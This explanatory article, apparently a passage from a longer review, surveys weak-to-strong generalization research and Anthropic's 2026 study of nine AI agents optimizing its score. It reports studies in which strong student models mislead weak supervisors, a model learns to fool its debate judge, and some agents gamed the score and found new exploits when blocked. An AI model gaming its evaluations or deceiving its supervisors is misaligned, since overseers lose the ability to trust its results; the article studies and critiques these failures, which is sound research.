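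Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompts work best on tasks that resemble text in the model's pretraining data. A prompt tends to make a base model continue the text as a human writer might, whereas finetuning can train it to give the best answer it can. If they are right, prompting would lose some of its advantage on superhuman tasks. They hoped to test this in later work.

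Prompting remains an awkward comparison for weak supervision because it can work better than finetuning. In Yang, Ma and Liu's mathematics experiments, Llama2-70b solved about twice as many GSM8K problems when its prompt included weak examples as it did after naive finetuning. Even where a prompt is enough, people would still need a way to tell whether the model's answers were right.

### No correct answers to check against

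Experimenters know that a student has outperformed its supervisor because they have the correct answers. Without those answers, people could see that the student disagrees with its supervisor on some questions, but not whether it was correcting the supervisor's mistakes or making its own.

EleutherAI argues that a method's success on old tasks is weak evidence that it will work on a new one. Results varied between datasets in its own experiments, and with both dataset and model size in OpenAI's. People therefore have to verify that a student generalized as hoped, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. EleutherAI compares this signal to a validation set, the held-out data that developers use to choose between methods. It concludes that weak-to-strong generalization is not a complete solution to scalable oversight.

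Some decisions don't require correct answers. For example, EleutherAI used only weak labels to decide when to stop training its students. But a validation set of weak labels measures agreement with the supervisor, so it can't show whether a disagreement is an improvement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that agreement between supervisor and student also isn't enough to identify which supervisor is worth more to the student when there are several to choose from.

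People could instead check the student on questions easy enough for them to answer. But they could then conclude that training had worked when it hadn't helped on the hardest questions, as an experiment in the appendix of the OpenAI paper shows. The experiment used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. OpenAI finetuned models with correct answers on puzzles rated below various cut-offs, from 800 to 1,300, and then tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2,000 or more. Finetuning generally improved average performance across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones the models did no better than without it, and sometimes slightly worse.

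On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the whole test set. So checking easy questions may be enough for some tasks, but people would need to know which tasks. Debate may also provide a more reliable signal, at least when the judge can check the debaters' claims.

### Anthropic's tests on harder conditions

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of related methods under conditions that developers are likely to meet in practice. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for answers that are, for example, confident and consistent with one another. Burns and three other researchers had introduced one such method, CCS, before the OpenAI paper. Easy-to-hard methods learn from correct labels on an easy task, in this case comparing numbers. The researchers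 used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme.

In one set of tests, the researchers added sycophantic remarks or unusual punctuation to solutions of GSM8K problems, or changed the tense, whether or not the solutions were correct. The most conspicuous of these features made the methods less accurate. Features already present in real text also caused this problem. On statements about politics, most methods picked up political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt clearly described the task.

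Another set of tests measured how well methods recognised malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because they responded to features such as length, and they often got worse on unbalanced data.

OpenAI's confidence loss could have a similar problem here, because on unbalanced data it would take the share of yes answers from the weak labels. If 1% of sequences are malicious and the supervisor mislabels 10% of the malicious ones and 10% of the harmless ones, it will label about 11% of all sequences malicious.

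The last set of tests mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be uncertain about those claims, but many were at least as confident about them as about the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly used its own answers as examples, classified every politically liberal answer as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and some methods learned only to tell mathematics from politics.

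Averaging several classifiers and combining the unsupervised and easy-to-hard approaches each sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well in all three sets of tests.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they describe its confidence losses as similar to the techniques they studied. The comparison is limited because weak labels give the student some information about which distinction the supervisor means. A supervisor that can roughly tell true from false might steer the student away from political leaning. But if political leaning also influences the supervisor, its labels would reinforce the problem.

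The researchers are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. If people used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways humans would miss, they would have no correct answers to test it on. A method that had done well on ordinary benchmarks could be inadequate, and nobody would know until it failed catastrophically.

### Students that mislead their supervisors

Burns and colleagues assume that the base model is very capable but has no long-term goals of its own, and so has no reason to deceive anyone. They list this as an assumption to test, not one they believe by default. A student with its own goals could behave well wherever its supervisor could check and badly elsewhere.

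Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for a similar pattern in models with two conflicting goals. (Wenkai Yang is not the Yang who worked on mathematics.) The supervisor taught the student to prefer harmless answers, using 4,000 weak labels. The researchers then compared three versions of the student:

- One learned only from the weak labels.
- One also got a reward during training whenever it preferred the harmful answer.
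- One also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. The student got some test cases wrong only because of the second goal. Their deception score is the share of these cases in which the strong model knew the answer and the weak model did not. If the second goal caused 100 extra mistakes and only the strong model knew the answer in 30 of them, the score would be 0.3.

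In reward modelling with GPT-2 and OPT models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose as the student became more capable and fell as the supervisor became more capable. The pattern was similar when the student was given only the supervisor's preferred answer, without its confidence, and in tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single run.

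Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception. That is too strict, because even randomly distributed mistakes would sometimes fall on cases where only the strong model knew the answer. They checked how common these cases were with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor. With more capable students, the score rose faster than the share of these cases, so having more of them doesn't fully explain its rise.

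But the training formula can explain part of the pattern without any deception. In the reward modelling version with a reward for harmful predictions, a student that already leans towards the harmful answer does best by predicting the weak label divided by 1.5. If the label gives the harmless answer a probability of 0.6, the best prediction is 0.4, and the student stays on the harmful side. If the label is 0.9, the best prediction is 0.6, and training pushes the student back to the harmless side. The dividing line is a label of 0.75, which is also the researchers' cut-off for whether the supervisor knows the answer. The second goal therefore has most influence where they count the supervisor as ignorant. This doesn't cover the version with helpfulness data, though a second goal may also have more influence there when labels are uncertain or unreliable.

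The researchers tried to fix the problem by training only on correct, confident weak labels, but this did not help. They suggest that the student may infer from its training examples what the supervisor doesn't know. A simpler possibility is that filtering removed the examples that would have taught the student to be harmless in those cases. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student consistently lowered the scores, but a substantial problem remained.

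They also compared students trained only on weak labels with models trained on correct labels, to see whether deception arose without a second goal. The pattern was similar, but they acknowledge that this may reflect errors in the weak labels rather than deception.

A later study measured something slightly different. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, counted the share of the student's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the supervisor was uncertain. "Confidently wrong" meant giving the right answer less than 25% confidence, and "uncertain" meant between 25% and 75%. They trained Llama models on two sets of preference data, using ordinary finetuning or reinforcement learning at each stage:

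| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Finetuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Finetuning | RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | Finetuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

With the same supervisor and dataset, the share was always higher when the student learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so they may have missed some of the risk. The supervisor's training also affected the share, but when the student used RLAIF, the effect went in opposite directions on the two datasets.

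Osooli and colleagues suggest that a wide spread in the student's confidence could be an early warning. Across the eight settings, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their measure. Some correlation is expected, because a model whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. They call the evidence exploratory and have not shown that reducing the spread would reduce the errors. Their measure requires correct preferences to identify the errors, but not a ceiling run.

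Both studies show that a student's mistakes can cluster where its supervisor is least able to notice them. This is dangerous whatever the cause, but neither study shows that a student intended to mislead. *When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer to the original worry. It uses a weaker model trained for honesty to supervise stronger AI agents on their own behaviour. It puts the agents under pressure and measures whether they take harmful actions, report them deceptively, and keep up the deception when questioned further.

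### Weaknesses of PGR

PGR is sensitive to noise when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, and it is undefined when there is no gap between them. EleutherAI left out four datasets because PGR was undefined for them. One of EleutherAI's graphs also cuts off some extremely low values.

Small gaps can also distort average PGRs. Suppose a student recovers 10 points of a 20-point gap on one dataset, and on another, where the gap is 1 point, it scores 2 points below its supervisor. Its PGRs are 0.5 and −2, so the average is −0.75, even though the student gained far more accuracy than it lost. Dividing the total gain of 8 points by the total gap of 21 gives 0.38, which describes the result better. OpenAI reported medians for its language tasks, which also limits the effect of extreme values.

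A high PGR may also reflect what the student could do before it was trained on the weak labels, as with Qwen3-14B in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments. Reporting the student's accuracy with a good prompt next to PGR would show how much the labels added.

Finally, PGR measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, whereas a reward model in use scores an assistant whose training rewards it for finding the reward model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay accurate during that training. The debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues give reason for doubt, because the strong model learned to fool its judge when there was no critic.

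## What happened when AI agents were set to raise the score in 2026?

In April 2026, nine AI agents at Anthropic reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two of the company's researchers had reached 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents' best method also worked well on mathematics and moderately well on coding. Another of the agents' methods made no measurable difference to a much larger model. The agents clearly found better ways to train one small model on the labels of another, but it's much less certain that they found methods worth using elsewhere.

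### Why Anthropic chose this problem

Alignment has more promising research directions than researchers, so Wen and colleagues wanted AI agents to take over the well-specified problems and leave people more time for the vaguer ones that need human judgement. An agent working alone has to know whether its latest idea was an improvement, and on most alignment problems nobody can tell it reliably. In weak-to-strong training, a program can measure improvement by calculating PGR from a list of predictions. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, acknowledges that this makes the problem unusually well suited to automation.

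The researchers also hoped the answers would be useful. If agents found a method for training strong models on weak supervision in any field, people could use it to train agents for research tasks that have no score, such as deciding the scope of a project. The method would have to work far beyond the task on which the agents found it.

### The models, the tasks and the agents

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small assistant model, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the student was much more capable than the supervisor, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. The student comes from a later generation of Qwen models and has eight times as many parameters as the supervisor, a far smaller gap than the widest in OpenAI's experiments.

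The agents worked on chat preferences, using a public-data version of the reward modelling task, where OpenAI's student models had recovered the least of the performance gap. Half of the test data resembled the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3), and the other half came from two other datasets (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2).

In two further tasks, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. The researchers used these tasks only to test methods that agents had developed on chat preferences, because they had found that agents could score well on them without using either the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge.

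Wen and colleagues kept OpenAI's weak supervisor, ceiling run and score, but let the agents use any training method that brought out the student's abilities without correct labels, even if the student didn't learn mainly from weak labels. In OpenAI's experiment, a high PGR meant that the student had generalized beyond its supervisor. Here it means that the student came close to its ceiling without correct labels, possibly with very little help from the supervisor.

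The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, which contained no correct labels for the training or test questions. They shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and a server returned the PGR for any predictions they submitted. Each agent began with a short, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. After that, it chose its own ideas and experiments.

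Without different starting points, nine agents soon settled on similar ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the researchers' 0.23. More detailed instructions also hurt performance. In preliminary tests, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could first run a small experiment to check whether an idea made sense.

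### From 0.23 to 0.97

To set a baseline, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- naive finetuning
- finetuning only on the labels about which the supervisor was confident
- unsupervised elicitation
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge

The best of these reached 0.23. The researchers also tried prompting the student without training it, using a prompt Anthropic had optimized for its own base models. Most of the five baselines scored around 0.2. They included OpenAI's simplest method but none of its best-known improvements: the confidence loss, bootstrapping and generative finetuning.

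The nine agents reached a score of 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, and the computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues say that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the comparison is uneven. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' baseline code. If the two people each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. A large amount of cheap, automated experimentation beat a week of careful tuning, but the result doesn't show what people would have achieved with the same freedom, time and computing.

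The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolutionary search | Looks for a consistent true-or-false direction in the student's activations, then adjusts the student until its verdicts are confident and don't depend on the order of the two answers | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Estimates how reliable each weak label is and corrects it using the strong model's own view | 0.78 |
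| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own representation of the data | 0.75 |
| Two-phase curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trusts a label less if the student's error on that example hardly falls during training | 0.62 |

The method that scored 0.97 is not one of the five. The best of those in the table relies on CCS, the earlier unsupervised method from Burns and others. It uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction CCS finds means "better", and then to train the model for a first round. The evolutionary search that follows uses no labels. Much of the method's success may therefore come from unsupervised elicitation, with the weak labels serving only to identify the task.

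The two-phase curriculum is surprising because it is so simple. OpenAI and, later, Uzunoğlu and colleagues had found little benefit in selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence, and the human baselines included a version of this method. The curriculum adds a second, gentler phase of training on all the labels. If such a small change raises PGR by more than 0.4, the human researchers probably missed a lot of easy improvement in their baselines. But part of the 0.68 may come from picking the best of many attempts.

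### How the posterior-label method works

Like OpenAI's confidence loss, the posterior-label method combines the weak label with the strong model's own prediction, but it estimates how much to trust the supervisor on each example.

1. **Get the strong model's view.** Before any finetuning, the strong model chooses between answers A and B under several differently worded prompts, with the answers in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six results, each measuring how strongly the model favours A. Their average gives its opinion, and their spread shows how stable that opinion is.
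2. **Look for signs of an unreliable label.** For each example, the method records how confident the supervisor was, the average and spread from step 1, and whether the two models agree.
3. **Estimate the supervisor's error rates.** A small statistical model uses these signs to predict two probabilities, that the supervisor picks A when A is better and that it picks A when B is better. Nobody knows which answer is better, so the method chooses the error rates that make the whole set of weak labels most probable, given the strong model's opinions.
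4. **Combine the two views.** Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, turns the strong model's opinion and the weak label into a new probability that A is better. This is the posterior label.
5. **Train and repeat.** The strong model trains on the posterior labels. Its new predictions then replace the original opinions, and the method estimates the error rates and the labels again. It does this twice.

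Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. On an example where the supervisor seems reliable, it might pick B 80% of the time when B is better and 20% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the new label favours B. On an example where the supervisor is barely better than guessing, the two rates might be 55% and 45%. The same calculation gives 0.66, and the label stays with A. Before training, the method also makes confident labels sharper and uncertain ones softer.

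The weakness is in step 3. Without correct answers, the method can judge the supervisor's labels only by comparing them with the strong model's predictions. If both models make the same mistake, the method will treat the label as reliable and reinforce the mistake. It also requires the strong model to make useful predictions before training.

### Tests on other tasks and on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding tasks. They could retune the settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The method that had scored 0.97 reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its coding score was still about twice the human baseline. According to Anthropic, the second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The researchers explain that this method relies heavily on the strong model's predictions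 before training, which were much less accurate on code.

The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents found something more general than a trick that works only on chat data. But both tests involved choosing between two verdicts, so they covered a narrow range of tasks. Wen and colleagues list transfer between small and large models as an open problem and expect it to be difficult in both directions. For example, ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones.

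The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using Anthropic's own training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to step 1, where the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to reply with only A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced clearer preferences.

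Accounts differ on which method this test used. Anthropic's summary says that the researchers tried the agents' most effective method on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this and reports that the effect vanished in production. The technical report by Wen and colleagues says it was the posterior-label method, which had scored 0.78. There is therefore no evidence either way on whether the 0.97 method works on a production model.

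### What a score of 0.97 means

Even with a PGR of 0.97, the student can still make many mistakes, because its ceiling is itself only what a small model achieves.

The ceiling may also have been too low for some of the comparisons. The server calculated PGR from the predictions alone, so it must have used the same ceiling for every method. But the 0.93 method trains the student 16 times and averages the results, which usually improves accuracy whatever the labels are. When OpenAI added an extra training step for reward modelling, it gave the ceiling model that step too. Averaging 16 training runs on correct labels might well have set a higher ceiling, which would have lowered the agents' PGR.

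A larger problem is that the agents could submit predictions any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which the agents used to choose between methods. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose an agent submits 100 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.85, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.04. The best of the 100 will score about 0.95 on average.

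Luck of this kind can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the best method's result on mathematics makes it unlikely that the improvement was mostly chance. But small differences between the top scores mean little, and 0.97 is probably an overestimate of what the method would score on new chat data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the same group's next project, set agents to reduce ten alignment failures, measured on several benchmarks plus one the agents never saw. It warned that the best score among about 150 methods is biased upwards.

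Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and that they don't invalidate the results. None of the researchers had predicted the methods the agents used, and when the researchers changed the environment to block these methods, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Unfamiliar test questions didn't reliably expose the problem, because in mathematics and coding, ideas that exploited patterns in the data still did well on them. The researchers recommend having agents work on several datasets at once and then testing their ideas on new ones.

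The student never trained on correct labels, but the server used them to score each submission, so the search for training methods depended on them. OpenAI's researchers also relied on correct labels when they picked their methods by hand, but nine agents with unlimited submissions can use far more of that information. People supervising a superhuman model could apply a method found this way, but they couldn't run the search on the task they cared about, because they would have no correct labels to score it with.

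### How researchers have interpreted the result

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a measurable outcome. They expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. They also question the importance of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are promising, because agents that can test many varied ideas cheaply may not need it. The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

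The study supports the first conclusion for one problem with short experiments. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the researchers had already picked the problem, the models and the score, and their nine starting points made a clear difference. In *Import AI 454* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the study a very early sign that AI research could be automated. In his view, people's only meaningful contribution was proposing research directions. This leaves out the researchers' considerable effort to make the tasks hard to exploit, which didn't fully succeed.

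Jan Leike, who co-wrote both the 2023 and 2026 studies, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that progress is measurable in many areas of alignment. He lists weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and unsupervised elicitation as areas where PGR measures progress. For some of the others, he suggests writing detailed marking criteria and refining them until they are hard to exploit.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* places the study in an early stage of automation, in which people invent the measure and agents optimize it. In a later stage, agents would also invent ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and measures like PGR, and do much of the work that is hardest to check. The researchers argue that many important alignment tasks have no clear criteria and that people make systematic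 errors in judging them. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on small models reveals about a superhuman one. If agents learn to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

This doesn't make the 0.97 wrong, but it limits what we can conclude from it. The score measures how close a student has come to its ceiling, not whether small models are a good stand-in for people. Bowkis and colleagues add that measures designed by agents may contain flaws that are harder to spot, and that all research optimizing those measures would inherit the flaws.

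Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and baselines, so other groups can check the result on the same models. By October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a rerun of the method that scored 0.97. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, bases one of its 13 research tasks on Wen and colleagues' environment to test whether AI models can detect other agents gaming their scores.

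## Would others have built the same experiment without OpenAI?

Somebody else would probably have run a similar experiment within a year or two, because its parts were public and a basic version was cheap to run. It's less likely that so many groups would have settled on the same design and score. Before December 2023, alignment researchers had proposed experiments of this kind but run few of them. Machine learning researchers had trained many student models that outperformed their teachers, but had not connected this to superhuman AI.

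### Proposals from alignment researchers

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, wanted researchers to practise on models that were already more capable than some people. Her example was GPT-3, which had been trained on enough text about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate those strangers instead. She proposed a test that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability at some task falls between that of experts and that of a less capable group. The less capable group has to get the model to match the experts' judgement, and the experts' answers are used only to check the result.

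Sandwiching already had a supervisor who knows less than the model, and it kept correct answers out of the training. Cotra expected methods that worked in this setting to have a good chance of working on models better than all humans, and OpenAI's experiment depends on the same extrapolation. Her proposal was stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because OpenAI trained its weak supervisors on correct labels. The main drawback of sandwiching is that it needs people, and setting up an experiment with them usually takes several weeks.

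In 2022, Sam Bowman, a researcher then visiting Anthropic, proposed replacing the non-experts with a weaker language model, so that a test would take only hours. Burns and colleagues cite his proposal and acknowledge that their experiment resembles it. In one of Bowman's examples, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones. In another, a model that can take in only a short text asks questions of a model that has read a long document. In both, the weak model gets help from the strong one, whereas OpenAI's supervisor labels examples without any input from the student.

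Bowman saw that researchers would learn nothing about oversight from his proposed experiment if the two models differed only in ability, because the weaker one would do best by handing over the whole task. OpenAI's design avoids this problem because the supervisor can't hand anything over.

Some of Bowman's readers came even closer to OpenAI's experiment. One wanted the large model to learn what the small one was trying to do, and imagined a slightly modified large model that did it, perhaps produced by training a classifier. Another suggested chess, with a weak player, a strong but unreliable assistant and an expert whose performance set the target. There the weak player learns from the strong one, which is the reverse of OpenAI's setup.

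In a more theoretical predecessor, eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked how to get a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. Their problem had no standard experiment. Burns and colleagues present their setup as a general way to study such problems empirically.

### Students that had already beaten their teachers

Burns and colleagues name two earlier groups, Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2020), whose student models were at least as capable as their teachers. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes Xie's method, Noisy Student. A teacher model labels new images, and a student model, often larger, learns from the teacher's confident labels together with correct ones. The researchers make the student's task harder by altering the images and randomly skipping layers of the network.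 The student then becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats a few times.

This resembles the bootstrapping that OpenAI used for chess. But in both groups' work, the student started from random weights and also saw correct labels, so their experiments couldn't show whether weak labels alone are enough to bring out what a model learned in pretraining.

Programmatic weak supervision came closer. People write rough rules instead of labelling examples one by one. One example is the two-word rule for film reviews that Hunter Lang and colleagues used to test their expansion theory. A program combines the rules into labels, and researchers typically finetune a pretrained network on those labels. The network is far more capable than the rules and can learn without any correct labels. Lang and colleagues report that this approach has had great success in language, vision and healthcare, partly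 because the network outperforms the labels it was trained on. The field had a shared benchmark, WRENCH, by 2021.

So the central effect was already familiar to some researchers, but their method lacked a supervisor that experimenters could make gradually more capable. A rule about the word "incredible" doesn't have larger and smaller versions, so experimenters can't use it to measure how the student's gain changes as the supervisor improves. The field also had a practical aim, to save the cost of labelling.

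Language models were also starting to replace the rules. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022), which Hunter Lang co-wrote, describes training a large prompted model and a smaller one on each other's labels, so the smaller model sometimes taught the larger. The trained models often outperformed the labels they had learned from. In a later theoretical paper, Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper and nine other works from 2021 to 2023 as examples of a trend of training one language model on another's outputs. They add that this works even when the teacher is the less powerful model.

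| Predecessor | Supervisor | Did the student train on correct answers? | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-expert people | No | A quick way to run it |
| Bowman's version | A weaker language model | No | Training the strong model on the weak model's labels |
| Furlanello and Xie | A network no more capable than the student | Yes | A pretrained student that learns only from weak labels |
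| Programmatic weak supervision | Hand-written rules | Not necessarily | Supervisors of varying ability and a link to superhuman AI |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | People | No | A standard experiment |

### What OpenAI added

Burns and colleagues announced the paper as a new research direction. That is fair for alignment research, but less so for machine learning as a whole. Their combination was new, and so was the size of the capability gap between student and teacher. They were interested in gaps like that of a supervisor at third-grade level producing a student at twelfth-grade level, whereas in most earlier research the student was no more capable than the teacher.

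The ceiling run was a smaller step, because Bowman's description of sandwiching already included an option to repeat the procedure with an expert and check that the results were the same. PGR replaced that check with a fraction, so researchers could measure partial success and compare methods. This is useful when every method falls short, as OpenAI's did on reward modelling.

Outsiders could have supplied everything except the GPT-4 family, with its wide range of model sizes. EleutherAI's replication without it found the basic effect but little benefit from the confidence loss, so another group would probably have missed OpenAI's largest gain. That group's paper would have been sound but less striking, and fewer people might have followed it up.

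OpenAI also offered money. The terms of OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a programme it launched with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in December 2023, were:

- $10 million in total, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers
- one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs
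- no requirement for earlier work on alignment
- a decision within four weeks of the closing date

Aschenbrenner (2023), who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, gave the grant deadline as 18 February, so applicants had about nine weeks. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed, without citing a source, that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures.

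Weak-to-strong generalization was first on the programme's list of topics, but the list also included interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and several others. The programme therefore spent at most $10 million on weak-to-strong research, and probably much less. At the stated grant sizes, it could have funded anywhere from five large grants to a hundred small ones across all topics.

The theoretical work of Hunter Lang and colleagues shows why it's hard to tell how much these grants changed. One of them partly paid for the work, and the paper used OpenAI's name for the effect. But Lang and his co-author David Sontag had been publishing on models that outperform the labels they were trained on since 2022, and their theory builds on mathematics that goes back to a 1998 result on co-training. They might well have written a similar paper about weak supervision without OpenAI, though its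 title might not have caught the attention of alignment researchers.

### Parallel work in late 2023 and early 2024

The closest parallel appeared about a month after OpenAI's paper. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked how to train models on problems that are too hard for people to label correctly, and tested easy-to-hard generalization as an answer. They describe the OpenAI paper as concurrent work, which is believable because their study uses four datasets and seven measures of difficulty, a lot to begin and finish in a month.

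Hase and colleagues also use a model in place of people in one part of their study. Six of their measures reflect difficulty for humans, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how difficult the question is for a model, and they use it to simulate a future in which a strong model has to solve problems that people can't label.

Their score is the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

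SGR = (trained on easy data − untrained) / (trained on hard data − untrained)

All three terms are the strong model's results on hard questions, and "untrained" means that it answers without examples or finetuning. The formula has the same form as PGR, but it measures improvement from the untrained strong model's score instead of the weak supervisor's. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 50%, the untrained strong model 65%, the trained strong model 70% and the ceiling is 75%. PGR is then 20/25 = 0.8, while this formula gives only 5/10 = 0.5.

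Hase and colleagues argue that their zero point matters when an untrained strong model is already much better than a trained weak one. They are right, and later results with Qwen3-14B showed how much better than reality PGR can make results look in that situation. They also criticise OpenAI for using "unidentified" language tasks, which seems mistaken, since EleutherAI was able to use the same 22 datasets.

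It is harder to tell how independent the score was. The name "Supervision Gap Recovered" is so close to OpenAI's "performance gap recovered" that OpenAI may have influenced it, even if it didn't influence the experiments. But dividing an improvement by the largest possible improvement is a natural idea, and another group could easily have thought of it on its own.

Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, reported a related effect in the same month as OpenAI, without referring to its paper. The student model outscored its teacher at working out the grammatical structure of sentences. The teacher was Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and the student was T5-base, which is about 800 times smaller. With 50 correctly labelled examples in its prompt, Codex scored 74.5 on a standard set of sentences. T5-base scored 0 when trained on those 50 examples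 alone, but 77.2 when trained on a large number of Codex's labels.

Zhao found that the student learned the teacher's more accurate labels first and could then improve on the others. Zhao therefore proposed keeping the labels that a first student had learned well and having that student relabel the rest, which raised the score to 78.6. Shi and colleagues later used a similar method to reduce overfitting in weak-to-strong training. Zhao's work is good evidence that others were noticing students that corrected their teachers, but it gives little reason to think they were about to build OpenAI's experiment, because Zhao's main comparison has a large model teaching a small one, as in ordinary distillation.

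Sun and colleagues published *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* in March 2024. They train a model to evaluate solutions to easy mathematics problems, then use it to supervise another model on hard ones. They present this as an analogy for supervising superhuman AI and use OpenAI's term "superalignment" for the goal. The idea of learning from easy tasks predates OpenAI's paper, but Sun and colleagues published three months after it, so their framing can't count as independent.

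### How long might it have taken?

The argument that others would soon have built the experiment is that little was left to do, and that the existing work had not required a large laboratory. Bowman had replaced the person with a small model, researchers in weak supervision were finetuning pretrained students on flawed labels, and Hase and colleagues were measuring how much of a gap such training could close.

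In a similar case, Christiano led a 2020 project that trained a model to summarise text from human feedback. Cotra guessed that without him, a paper of similar scale and quality might not have appeared for another year or so. If anything, weak-to-strong training would probably have taken less time to reinvent, because it needs no human labellers.

However, nobody had run the experiment in this form, though it had been possible for years. OpenAI had released all sizes of GPT-2 by the end of 2019. In later tests by Sang and colleagues, GPT-2 XL outperformed the smaller model that supervised it, GPT-2 Medium. Anyone with a modest budget could have found this four years before OpenAI's paper, although far fewer people in 2019 were worried about supervising superhuman language models.

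The proposals hadn't led to much research either. About 20 months after Cotra's post, one reader who admired it knew of little sandwiching work and named Bowman's project as the main follow-up. The reader suspected that researchers would rather make models more useful than deliberately handicap them for the sake of understanding. OpenAI's paper removed much of that obstacle by giving researchers code to run and a score to try to improve.

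Without OpenAI, researchers might have settled on easy-to-hard generalization instead, since Hase and colleagues had a working experiment and a score by January 2024. That would have addressed the same worry about human supervision, but researchers would have learned much less about whether a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes.

### The same authors in 2023 and 2026

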